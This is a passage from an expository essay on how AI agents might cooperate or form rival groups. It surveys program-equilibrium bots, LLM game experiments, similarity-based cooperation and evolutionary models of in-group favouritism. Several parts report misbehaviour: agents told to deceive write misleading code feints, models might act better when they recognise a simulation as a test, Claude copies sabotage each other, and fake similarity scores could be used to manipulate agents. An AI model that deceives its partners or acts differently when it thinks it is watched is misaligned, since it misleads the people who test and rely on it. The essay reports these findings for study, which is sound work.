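Suppose the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof. Each FairBot would find the proof, conclude that the other one cooperates, and cooperate too, so the statement would be true. This reasoning uses only the definitions of the two programs, so it can be carried out within the proof system. The system can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate. The same reasoning doesn't lead to mutual defection, because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation and defects only when it fails to find one.

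Two FairBots can cooperate even if their comments, programming languages or, within limits, proof systems differ. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it could earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, and their PrudentBot corrects it by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, so it cooperates with more programs than CliqueBot does, but it exploits programs that always cooperate.

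FairBot can't search through infinitely many proofs. Oesterheld reports Critch's result that a version limited to proofs of, say, a million characters can still cooperate with itself. But Barasz and colleagues say their programs are often very far from efficient. All of these programs are also tiny, while a language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can currently prove how one will behave in an open-ended negotiation.

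### Cooperation by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simpler program that doesn't need proofs. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, e. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move.

The program's small chance e of cooperating outright prevents an endless loop. When two copies meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on until one run cooperates without running the other program. Each earlier run then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate. This takes 1/e runs on average, or ten if e is 0.1. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move.

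If e is too large, the program is easy to exploit. Against an opponent that always defects, it cooperates with probability e and otherwise copies the defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the defector earns

5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e.

This is less than the 3 from cooperating as long as e is below 0.5. But an opponent can also randomise. Suppose it cooperates with probability p. The simulating program then cooperates with probability

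q = e + (1 − e)p,

and the opponent's average payoff is

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The first term is for mutual cooperation, the second for exploiting the program, and the third for mutual defection. Substituting for q gives

1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)p − (1 − e)p².

At p = 1, the payoff is 3. Cooperation is stable if no smaller p gives a higher payoff. Because the payoff curve bends downwards, this is true exactly when the curve is rising or flat at p = 1. Its slope there is (3 − 5e) − 2(1 − e) = 1 − 3e, so cooperation is stable exactly when e is at most 1/3.

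At e = 0.4, for example, a constant defector earns only 2.6, but an opponent that cooperates five times out of six earns about 3.02. This is slightly more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating, which is enough to break the equilibrium.

An opponent that almost always cooperates gains 2 each time it defects instead, since it gets 5 rather than 3. The program copies that defection with probability 1 − e, and the opponent then loses 3. Cooperation is stable if 3(1 − e) is at least 2, so e can be at most 1/3. The same condition applies to tit for tat in the repeated game, with the discount factor in place of 1 − e, so tit for tat needs a discount factor of at least about 0.67. When exploiting a cooperator gives 4 instead of 5, as in Oesterheld's 2022 note, e can be as high as 2/3.

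A lower e makes the program harder to exploit but requires longer chains of simulation. The program also relies on the opponent behaving the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A fixed program that receives the same input both times will do so, but a language model that recognised the simulation as a test might behave better in it than in the real game.

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that programs of different designs can cooperate with each other. The table gives the average payoff of the program in each row against the program in each column, with e set at 0.1.

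| | Copy-only | FairBot | PrudentBot | Simulating | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Simulating | 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program form one trust cluster, although their code and methods differ. The copy-only program is outside the cluster because it cooperates only with its own copies.

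The cluster can include both PrudentBot and the simulating program only if PrudentBot's test is relaxed. The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would certainly defect against a program that always defects. The simulating program cooperates with such a program 10% of the time, so the original PrudentBot would defect against it. Oesterheld's version accepts an opponent that defects against a constant defector at least 90% of the time, so it and the simulating program cooperate.

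### What language models do with each other's programs

Language models can write programs for these games and read their opponents' programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing how well models read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name.

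These are 2025 models, and newer ones probably read code better. Still, an error in one case out of eight is a lot for an agent deciding whether to make itself vulnerable, and nobody had a reason to disguise these strategies. Models also did worse on programs that make random choices, such as Oesterheld's.

In the main experiment, pairs of Kimi K2 agents wrote Python programs that played ten rounds against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while it played. In each of ten rewriting rounds, the agents saw each other's programs and the results, and could rewrite their own. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. They played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins.

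Surprisingly, the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents, even though they were the only ones that regularly wrote feints, meaning code designed to mislead a reader. Honest agents mostly wrote defences and lost only a moderate amount of payoff to the others.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. The agents instead studied their opponents between rounds and wrote programs that responded to the history of play. About 90% of later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and closer to tit for tat. So even with perfect access to each other's code, these agents ended up relying largely on the kind of reciprocity that works without it.

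Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types multiply. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. So transparency made cooperation possible but did not ensure it. They also cite an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by trial and error failed to settle on cooperation. All of these games had two players, so none could show agents forming groups.

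### When agents are only partly alike

Two agents rarely have identical code, but they may make similar decisions. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies agents that see only a number measuring how different their policies are. An agent can cooperate if this number is below a threshold and defect otherwise. If its partner rewrites itself to exploit this rule, the number should rise, leading the agent to defect. Under certain assumptions about the measurement, if either agent in a stable pair ends up treating the other as different, they play an equilibrium of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

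The agents might also have no such rule and know only that they tend to choose alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that believes its partner will follow any change in its behaviour with probability b. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects a little more often gains 2 each time it does so and loses 3 each time its partner follows, so cooperation is stable if b is at least 2/3. In the paper's version of the dilemma, any b above 1/2 is enough.

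Many philosophers would reject this reasoning. A program that simulates its opponent responds to the opponent's code, whereas a similarity score only describes a correlation. According to causal decision theory, an agent should ignore correlations that it doesn't cause, and so defect even against a near-copy. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence of what its partner will do, so the agent should cooperate if the two are similar enough.

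Kundu and colleagues tested nine models by telling them how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but never above that. Each condition had a sample of ten decisions.

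The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated for selfish reasons. They often wrote about maximising their own payoff throughout, and as the score rose, they argued more often that their partner would reason the same way. They rarely expressed concern for joint welfare. Similarity was much less effective at producing cooperation among more than two players.

It is more troubling that the source of the score hardly affected the models' choices. Kundu and colleagues told them that it was based on scientific questions, moral dilemmas, personality tests or coin tosses. Only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, identified coin tosses and die rolls as uninformative about the partner. Even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score was 100%. In the earlier test, three models cooperated after being told only that a similarity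 score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues warn that a score without evidence behind it may be "merely a persuasive label", and that someone could use fake scores to manipulate agents.

Letting the models judge similarity themselves didn't solve this. After reading another model's answers and explanations, they usually rated it very similar to themselves, even on a difficult knowledge test where their answers differed a lot. On that test, the models' own scores led to substantial cooperation, while scores based on actual agreement led to almost universal defection. Scores based on agreement about moral questions or personality recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation.

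### Would copies form loyal clans?

If similarity encourages cooperation, exact copies should cooperate the most. Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that software emulations of human brains could form groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagined an economy of such emulations in which copies of the same person form clans and trust each other more than they trust outsiders.

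These predictions concern copies of a person, who start with the same memories and attachments. Copies of a language model start with the same weights, but their goals in a given task come largely from their instructions. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may run the same model while one seeks a low price and the other a high one. Expecting a copy to make the same choice doesn't help them much, because their roles give them different choices. Kundu and colleagues note that even in a symmetric game, an exact copy would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

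Experiments so far give little evidence that agents are loyal to each other because they share a model. Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), cited by Kundu and colleagues, found that cooperation depended on whether agents expected their partner to reason the same way, not on whether they shared a model. Copies of Claude given conflicting instructions have also sabotaged each other.

Copies can also fail each other without conflicting instructions. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, all the agents defected at the same moment. One possible explanation is that each agent planned to defect when it seemed best and expected the others to keep cooperating. An agent with this plan could get a payoff of 5 in that round against independent partners, but only 1 against copies with the same plan. An agent that knew the others would match it would have compared 3 for mutual cooperation with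 1 for mutual defection, and cooperated. Similarity therefore helps only if the agents take it into account, and can otherwise cause them to betray each other simultaneously.

Anthropic saw the same uniformity in harmless matters. When 30 agents began building a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models. An agent would then find it harder to predict its copies' choices from its own, which further weakens the case for clans.

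The case could become stronger as models improve. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding, from its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. Such models may be more willing to cooperate with agents they believe are similar to them. This gives them a reason to cooperate when their choices match, but it doesn't make copies loyal to each other when their principals' interests diverge.

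### Which code is really running?

An agent also has to know that the program it reads is the one that will act. A principal could show one program and run another, or change the instructions after the program is inspected. For a language-model agent, the visible code may be a short script that sends requests to a model on someone else's computer. Two agents with identical scripts could behave very differently because their models or instructions differ.

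Suppose that an agent running a copy-only program is shown the same program as its partner's code, and thinks there is a probability p that the partner is really running it. Otherwise, the partner is an impostor that always defects. Cooperating earns the agent 3p on average. If it had submitted a program that always defects, it would earn 1 either way, because a true copy would read that program and defect too. The copy-only program is therefore better if p is above 1/3.

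This is the same low threshold that applies to an agent that can't exploit its partner. Reading code restores it because an agent can't earn 5 by defecting against a partner that sees the defection coming. But an impostor that displays false code still earns 5 from every true copy, while true copies earn only 3 from each other. Outsiders therefore gain more from posing as copies when copies cooperate more reliably.

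## Why does trust stop at the edge of a group?

An agent may refuse an outsider because the two have no record together, or because it can't read the outsider's code. These reasons apply to one pair of agents at a time, so they don't explain why an agent would favour members of its own group that it has never met, or why a whole population would split into two hostile groups.

Evolutionary biologists and network theorists offer three explanations. Agents that help only those who share their label may do better than others and so be copied. Agents that each keep their own opinions of everyone's conduct may come to disagree about who is good. Agents may also adjust their opinions to agree with their friends and disagree with their enemies. Only the first explanation requires a visible label. All three come from models of very simple agents, and most of the authors had people or animals in mind.

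### Helping those who look alike

*Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) simulates 100 agents with no memory of each other. Each agent has a label, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. It helps another agent if the difference between their labels is no larger than its tolerance. Helping lowers the helper's score by 0.1 and raises the other agent's score by 1. In each generation, every agent gets three chances to help a randomly chosen agent. The simulation then compares each agent with another random one and copies whichever has the higher score. Each copy has a 10% chance of getting a new random label, and a 10% chance of a slight change in its tolerance.

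Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped in 73.6% of encounters. At first, they had random labels and high tolerance, and helped about 67% of the time. Agents with low tolerance then did better, because they received help from tolerant agents and gave little in return. In a typical run, helping fell to 43% of encounters by generation 70. But a few intolerant agents happened to have similar labels, so they helped each other and multiplied until 75–80% of the population belonged to one cluster.

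No cluster lasts. When no outsider has a label close enough to exploit the members, their tolerance drifts upwards. Eventually a mutant appears whose label is similar enough to attract their help but whose tolerance is too low to return it. Its copies spread, and since they share a label, they help each other and become the next cluster. Agents continue to favour their own group, but the dominant label keeps changing. The model therefore produces one dominant group at a time, with no lasting rival.

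The result also depends on how many chances agents get to help and on the cost of helping. With two chances per generation instead of three, agents helped only 4.3% of the time. With three chances and a cost of 0.5 instead of 0.1, they helped 24.7% of the time.

In 2002, Roberts and Sherratt raised a more serious objection. The difference between two identical labels is zero, and tolerance can't fall below zero, so these agents can't refuse an exact match. The simulation therefore excludes the most damaging agent, one that carries the group's label and helps nobody. In a cluster with identical labels, each member receives and makes an average of three donations a generation, so it scores 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. A member that refused everyone would score 3, and its copies would spread until the label no longer predicted help. In their reply, *Does similarity breed cooperation?* (2002), Riolo, Cohen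 and Axelrod conceded that agents in their model always help an exact match.

### Labels on a grid

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a model in 2006 in which agents can refuse to cooperate with agents that share their label. (Ross Hammond is not the Hammond who led *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.) The agents occupy a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent has one of four labels and follows one rule for neighbours with the same label and another for neighbours with a different label.

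In every cycle, one random newcomer arrives and each agent decides whether to help each of its neighbours (at most four). An agent starts the cycle with a 12% chance of leaving a copy. That chance rises by 3 percentage points for each neighbour that helps the agent and falls by 1 point for each neighbour the agent helps. The copy goes into an empty cell next to its parent, and each of its traits has a 0.5% chance of changing. Finally, every agent has a 10% chance of dying. The table shows the average shares over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles.

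| Strategy | Own label | Other labels | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Helps | Refuses | 75% |
| Humanitarian | Helps | Helps | 15% |
| Selfish | Refuses | Refuses | 8% |
| Traitorous | Refuses | Helps | 2% |

These shares changed little when Hammond and Axelrod halved or doubled the size of the grid, the number of labels or the amount by which helping lowered an agent's chance of reproducing.

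Because copies stay next to their parents, the grid fills with clusters, and the strategies compete where clusters meet. An agent on a border might have three neighbours from its own cluster and one from a cluster with another label. If the agent is ethnocentric and the outsider is humanitarian, the agent gets help from all four neighbours and helps three, so its chance of leaving a copy is 12 + 12 − 3 = 21%. The humanitarian helps four and gets help from three, so its chance is 12 + 9 − 4 = 17%. A humanitarian facing a selfish outsider also has a 17% chance, while the outsider has 15%. Humanitarians can therefore hold off selfish outsiders, and lose mainly to ethnocentric ones.

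A selfish agent is harder to stop inside a cluster that shares its label. If all four neighbours help it, its chance of leaving a copy is 24%, compared with 20% for an ordinary member. But its copies settle beside it and refuse to help each other, so the advantage shrinks as they spread. This answers Roberts and Sherratt only for agents whose copies stay close. *Symmetry-based reciprocity* makes the same criticism of label models in general. It argues that they work when agents often meet their own offspring, so the result ultimately comes from kin selection, the advantage of helping relatives that carry the same traits. In a companion paper, Hammond and Axelrod (2005) themselves found that labels alone may not sustain widespread cooperation unless agents start with a bias towards similar others.

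Cooperation on the grid doesn't need favouritism either. In reruns without the ethnocentric strategy, humanitarians made up about 84% of the population. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups. Favouritism wins in Hammond and Axelrod's version because it exploits generous outsiders, and everyone would do better without it. Masuda and Fu's 2015 review, *Evolutionary models of in-group favoritism*, concludes that favouritism can evolve under some conditions but doesn't arise easily on its own.

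### Generosity inside, hostility outside

Attacking outsiders goes much further than refusing to help them. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) asked how early humans could have evolved both self-sacrifice for their group and hostility to outsiders, when each puts the individual at a disadvantage. They simulated 20 groups of 26 people. Each person was either altruistic or not, and either tolerant or parochial, meaning hostile to other groups.

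Altruism and parochialism both seem to leave a person worse off. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 group members share, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant person in the other group, up to a total of 0.026, which parochial people miss out on.

War can reverse the result. A meeting is more likely to be hostile when the groups contain more parochial members. Only parochial altruists are willing to fight, and the probability that a hostile meeting turns into war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of them. If these shares are 70% and 50%, the probability is 20%. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, half of the losing group's survivors die too, and the winners' children replace the dead.

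Neither trait does well alone, but the two can persist together. A group that is hostile but not altruistic loses peaceful exchanges with other groups and has no one willing to fight. Altruists who aren't hostile start few wars, so their groups rarely displace others, and within every group they do worse than people who contribute nothing. The simulated population spends most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people are altruistic and 15% parochial, and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, both shares are about 85%, and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. The population can move from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations.

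Parochial altruists don't gain personally from fighting, and most would leave more offspring if they switched to another type. They persist because a victory mainly benefits the rest of their group, many of whom are also parochial altruists. Larger groups and more migration weaken this effect by making groups more alike.

The model shows that the two traits could have evolved together, but Choi and Bowles say they have no evidence of genes for either. They add that drawing conclusions about present-day behaviour would require a model that includes cultural learning, because teaching can easily redirect or override human parochialism. The historical claim is also disputed. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that other researchers explain human cooperation by the need to raise children and find food together.

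### What takes the place of reproduction?

Principals copy their software agents, so traits can spread among the agents without biological reproduction. Suppose a firm runs 50 purchasing agents and each month gives the instructions and memories of the ones that made the most money to the rest. This is close to what happens in Riolo and colleagues' simulation, which they say can also represent learning, with each agent adopting the label and tolerance of a better scorer. *Evolution of in-group favoritism* (Fu, Tarnita and colleagues, 2012) and *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism* (Hales and Edmonds, 2018) also study favouritism that can spread by imitation.

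What the firm counts as success then matters a great deal. An agent that accepts help from other firms' agents and gives none back will look like a good performer, but one that exploits its colleagues will not if the firm adds up the profits of all its agents. A firm that copies whatever makes money could therefore select for favouritism without intending to. Similarly, a customer that replaces a whole team of agents with copies of a more successful team rewards whatever made that team succeed, even if it harmed individual members. Choi and Bowles's wars have a similar effect, but a customer can replace a team without any hostility between the teams.

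Copying will favour a label only if the label and the behaviour are copied together. This might happen with a team name and a set of instructions when a firm copies a whole agent. It is less likely with a model family, because thousands of principals give the same model different instructions. The copies also have to meet each other often, as they do when a coding agent starts a dozen copies to work on one project, much like a parent on the grid with its offspring around it. Agents that deal with random strangers on an open market don't meet their copies often.

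Selection is also slow because it needs many rounds of copying, while a principal can rewrite every agent's instructions in an afternoon. Selection probably matters most where principals copy successful agents automatically and nobody checks why they succeed.

### How one misjudged act divides a group

Agents that see no labels can also split into groups. Suppose they help those who have behaved well towards others. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, because the reward for helping comes from a third party. The agents need a rule for judging conduct. Under a natural one, called stern judging, an agent is good if it helps good agents and refuses bad ones, and bad if it refuses a good agent or helps a bad one.

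Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, all consider each other good and follow this rule. D helps A, but C misreads what happened and records a refusal. No agent makes any other mistake.

| What happens | Opinion of A, B and D | Opinion of C |
|---|---|---|
| D helps A, and C misreads it as a refusal | D is good | D is bad |
| B helps D | B is good | B is bad, for helping a bad agent |
| A helps B | A is good | A is bad, for helping a bad agent |
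| C refuses to help A | C is bad, for refusing a good agent | C is good, for refusing a bad agent |

A single error has left C alone against the other three, and every later act confirms the division, even though all four correctly apply the same standard to what they believe. When A, B and D help each other, C sees bad agents helping bad agents. When they refuse to help C, they think they are refusing a bad agent, but C sees them refusing a good one.

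The order of events matters. If D had helped B before anyone else acted, C would have judged D good again and the disagreement would have ended. Bae, Shimada and Baek (2024) prove in *Exact Cluster Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity in Complete Graphs* that under stern judging, after one error, either the disagreement ends in this way or a single agent moves from one camp to the other.

But errors accumulate. Bae and colleagues find that when errors are rare, the population spends equal time in every possible division into two camps, counting full agreement as a division in which one camp is empty. Four agents have eight such divisions, so they all agree one-eighth of the time. For 20 agents, full agreement is one division out of 524,288, and in about 88% of the divisions the smaller camp has at least seven members. The agents are usually split because most of the possible divisions have two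 non-empty camps, even though nothing pushes the agents towards conflict.

A small change to the rule prevents this. Bae and colleagues compare stern judging with a rule they call L4, which lets a good agent stay good after helping a bad one. Under L4, C in the example would have kept its good opinion of B. This tolerance biases the population towards full agreement, and the bias grows with the number of agents.

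### Splits that begin with first impressions

A population can also divide without any error. *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity* (Oishi, Shimada and Ito, 2012) starts with agents whose opinions of each other are random, each considering any other agent good with probability p. Every agent sees every act and updates its opinion of the agent that acted.

There are 16 rules that judge an act by whether the agent helped and whether the observer considers the recipient good. Under 12 of them, at least one kind of act leads all observers to the same verdict, whatever they think of the recipient, so opinions gradually converge. Only stern judging produces two groups that each help their own members and refuse everyone else. Under this rule, two observers that agree about a recipient also agree about the agent that helped or refused it, while two that disagree reach opposite verdicts.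 Agreement and disagreement both spread until the population splits into two camps, with shares p and 1 − p.

The split makes life easier for agents that never help anyone. When such an agent refuses a member of one camp, that camp judges it bad. The other camp considers the victim bad, so it approves of the refusal and will help the refuser next time. The refuser therefore gets help in a share 2p(1 − p) of encounters and pays nothing. Agents that follow the rule help and get help whenever two members of the same camp meet, which happens in a share p² + (1 − p)² of encounters. If help is worth b to the recipient and costs the helper c, following the rule pays better when

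(b − c)(p² + (1 − p)²) > 2p(1 − p)b.

Solving for b/c gives the condition that Oishi and colleagues prove:

b/c > ½ [1 / (2p − 1)² + 1].

To sustain cooperation, help has to be worth about 1.3 times what the helper gives up if the camps hold 90% and 10% of the agents, and more than 3.6 times if they hold 70% and 30%. If the camps are equal, no benefit is large enough, because agents who refuse to help get help as often as everyone else. An even split therefore threatens cooperation inside the camps as well as between them.

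Only stern judging divides agents neatly into two camps, but private opinions cause problems under many other norms too. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, studied the "leading eight", a set of strategies for judging and acting that sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same opinions. When agents sometimes misperceived what others did, most of the eight were no longer stable, and even where one did evolve, cooperation could fall considerably. According to *We both think you did wrong* (2023), one disagreement can spread, even without further errors, until all opinions are bad or essentially random rather than split into camps.

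### Why shared records prevent the split

In the example with four agents, C's mistake was harmful because it affected only C's opinion. If all four had used a single record, they would have agreed on whether D helped or refused. If they had wrongly agreed that D refused, D would have suffered unfairly for a while, but its next good act would have restored its reputation with everyone. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that the classic results on the leading eight assume that a central authority assigns each reputation and the whole population adopts it.

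Software agents could technically share a record easily by reading the same database, but this is harder to organise between competing firms. If each firm shares records only among its own agents, trust between firms may suffer. In the model in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (2012), this arrangement alone produces favouritism, although no agent considers group membership when deciding whom to help. Members of each group agree with one another and cannot tell that another group saw the same events differently.

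A shared record also gives one false entry much more influence. If the record wrongly marks an innocent agent as bad, the whole population will condemn that agent at once, which is unlikely when opinions are private.

Agents can limit the damage without sharing anything if they score each other on a scale instead of judging each other simply "good" or "bad". *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* studies agents that do this. If C had kept a score for D, one apparent refusal after many good acts would have lowered the score slightly, and C would still have considered D good. B would then have done nothing wrong by helping D.

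The models leave out much of what real agents would do. Under stern judging, agents never ask each other why they acted. C could have asked B why it was helping a bad agent, or checked a log of D's first act, and the chain would have broken. The exact results of Bae and colleagues and of Oishi and colleagues also hold only if every agent sees every act and follows the same rule.

### Friends of friends and enemies of enemies

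The psychologist Fritz Heider suggested that people feel tension when their relations don't fit together, for example when two of their friends are enemies. Structural balance theory applies this idea to triangles of agents, in which each pair is marked + if they trust each other and − if they distrust each other. A triangle is balanced if it has an even number of minus signs. Three mutual friends therefore form a balanced triangle, and so do two friends with a common enemy. A triangle is unbalanced if one agent's two friends distrust each other, or if all three agents are enemies.

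Cartwright and Harary proved in 1956 that this rule allows at most two camps. Their proof covers networks with missing relations too, but it is easiest to follow when every pair has one. Pick any agent, say A, and put its friends in one camp with it and its enemies in another. Then check every other pair:

- Two friends of A already have two plus signs in their triangle with A, so the third sign must be +.
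- Two enemies of A have two minus signs, so they must trust each other.
- A friend and an enemy of A have one of each, so they must distrust each other.

Each agent therefore trusts its own camp and distrusts the other, unless A has no enemies and all the agents are in one camp. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 ways to assign trust or distrust to them, and only 32 of these are balanced.

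The rule against three mutual enemies is the least convincing part when applied to trust. Two purchasing agents that both find a seller unreliable shouldn't necessarily rely on each other. In 1967, Davis proposed a weaker rule that forbids only triangles with two plus signs and one minus sign. If A trusts B and B trusts C, then A and C must trust each other, so agents still form groups whose members trust everyone inside and nobody outside. But three or more groups can now all distrust each other, which raises the number of possible patterns for six agents from 32 to 203.

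Agents can reach balance without caring about it. Under stern judging, an observer's new opinion of an agent is positive exactly when the two hold the same opinion of the recipient. As Bae and colleagues point out, opinions then stop changing only when all triangles are balanced, so the private opinions in the four-agent example settled into two camps. A related rule, Judging, leads to Davis's pattern. It differs from stern judging only in that a bad agent that refuses to help another bad agent stays bad. The enemy of an enemy therefore remains an enemy, and several hostile groups can coexist.

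*Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) reports that the Judging norm divides a population into many antagonistic groups and produces the least cooperation of the leading eight norms. In *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* (2025), single errors make agents leave their groups or join others. This second paper cites cooperation rates of about 30% under Judging and about 50% under stern judging.

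### How opinions could harden into two camps

Balance theory describes the balanced patterns that relations can settle into, but not how they get there. Bae and colleagues note that agents who change one relation at a time, whenever doing so removes tension, can get stuck in patterns that are stable but still unbalanced.

Marvel and colleagues (2011) analysed a model that avoids this problem by letting relations have different strengths. Write x with subscripts i and j for how much agents i and j trust each other, with negative numbers for distrust, and X for the whole table of these numbers. The model is

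dX/dt = X².

This means that agent i's trust in agent j changes at a rate equal to the sum, over every agent k, of i's trust in k times k's trust in j. A third agent that i and j both trust or both distrust raises their trust in each other, and one they disagree about lowers it.

Suppose A and B trust each other at 2, B and C trust each other at 1, and A and C distrust each other at −2. Each relation changes at a rate equal to the product of the other two. The initial rate is 2 × (−2) = −4 for B and C, −2 × 1 = −2 for A and B, and 2 × 1 = 2 for A and C. The trust between B and C is weaker than the trust between A and B, and it also falls faster. It turns to distrust, and A and B end up in one camp against C.

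The outcome can be calculated in advance for any number of agents. A symmetric table X can be broken down into separate patterns, called eigenvectors, each with a strength, called an eigenvalue. In this model the patterns never change, and each strength s grows independently according to ds/dt = s², whose solution is

s(t) = s(0) / (1 − s(0)t).

A positive strength reaches infinity at time 1/s(0), so the pattern that starts out strongest gets there first and dominates the others. That pattern gives each agent a positive or negative number. Agents with the same sign end up trusting each other, and agents with opposite signs end up as enemies. In the example, the strongest pattern starts with a strength of about 2.37 and puts A and B on one side and C on the other. The split is complete at about time 0.42.

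Marvel and colleagues proved that, apart from exceptional starting points, a population ends up in either universal trust or two hostile camps. In a large population with random first opinions, everyone comes to trust everyone if the average first opinion is positive, and the population splits if it is zero or negative.

The model can describe at most the early stages of a split, because its equation lets trust become infinite, which real trust can't. It also assumes that trust is mutual and that agents learn nothing from each other's conduct, so their opinion of a new partner depends only on its existing friendships and enmities, not on its reliability. An agent that checks its partners' work has better information about them than those relationships provide, and should give it more weight.

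### When a label takes over

Camps that form through private opinion have no label at first, but if they happen to match company lines, an agent can save effort by judging strangers by their company. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012) models agents that keep a single reputation for each outside group instead of one for each member. Favouritism can then persist because one member's refusal to cooperate damages the whole group's reputation, and a member that behaves well gets little individual credit.

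This makes it hard to work out how a division arose, but an experimenter could separate the causes by changing what agents can see. Hiding labels should end favouritism that depends on them, but not break up camps based on agents' private opinions of one another. Giving every agent the same record of conduct from the start should prevent those camps, but would do little about an inherited preference for a label. To test for a pull towards balance, the experimenter could hold a partner's conduct fixed, tell agents only whom that partner trusts, and see whether their opinion of it changes. With language models, an experimenter can make each of these changes separately and run the same agents again, which is impossible with a human society.

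## Do language-model agents favour their own group?

People favour their own group even when the groups are based on something trivial. In 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted participants by criteria such as which abstract painter they preferred, then had them divide rewards among the others. Participants knew only which group each recipient belonged to, yet they gave more to their own group. Psychologists have since repeated this minimal-group experiment with people of different ages and cultures.

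Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the human habit of favouring one's own group. Researchers have tested whether agents give more to members of their own group and whether they believe them more readily.

### Favouritism in small gestures

*Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026) simulated populations of 20 agents, split evenly between two groups called Kappa and Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent met a random partner and could compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, criticise it, gossip to it about a third agent or stay neutral. Lee ran the simulation 20 times per condition with each of six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

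When agents could see their partner's label, all six models treated insiders better. Llama 3.1 complimented insiders about 12 percentage points more often than outsiders. Qwen3, the most biased model, stayed neutral towards outsiders about 30 points more often than towards insiders. One Qwen3 agent met an outsider and an insider in consecutive turns. It had the same trust score for both, but it greeted the outsider neutrally and complimented the insider.

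The bias disappeared when Lee hid the partner's label, because an agent can't discriminate by a label it can't see. A more informative test cut the label mentions in each turn's instructions from as many as 21 to two. Between 34% and 80% of the bias remained, depending on the model.

An auditor would have to look at who received the compliments to find this bias, because counting each type of action would not reveal it. No model criticised or gossiped more when labels became visible, and each action's share of Llama's total changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

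Scarcity didn't increase the bias either. Lee limited each agent to two cooperative acts or alliance offers in every ten turns, and the average bias was lower in all six models than without the limit. However, the simulation turned any further attempts into neutral acts, which may have hidden some favouritism. The two groups also weren't competing for a prize.

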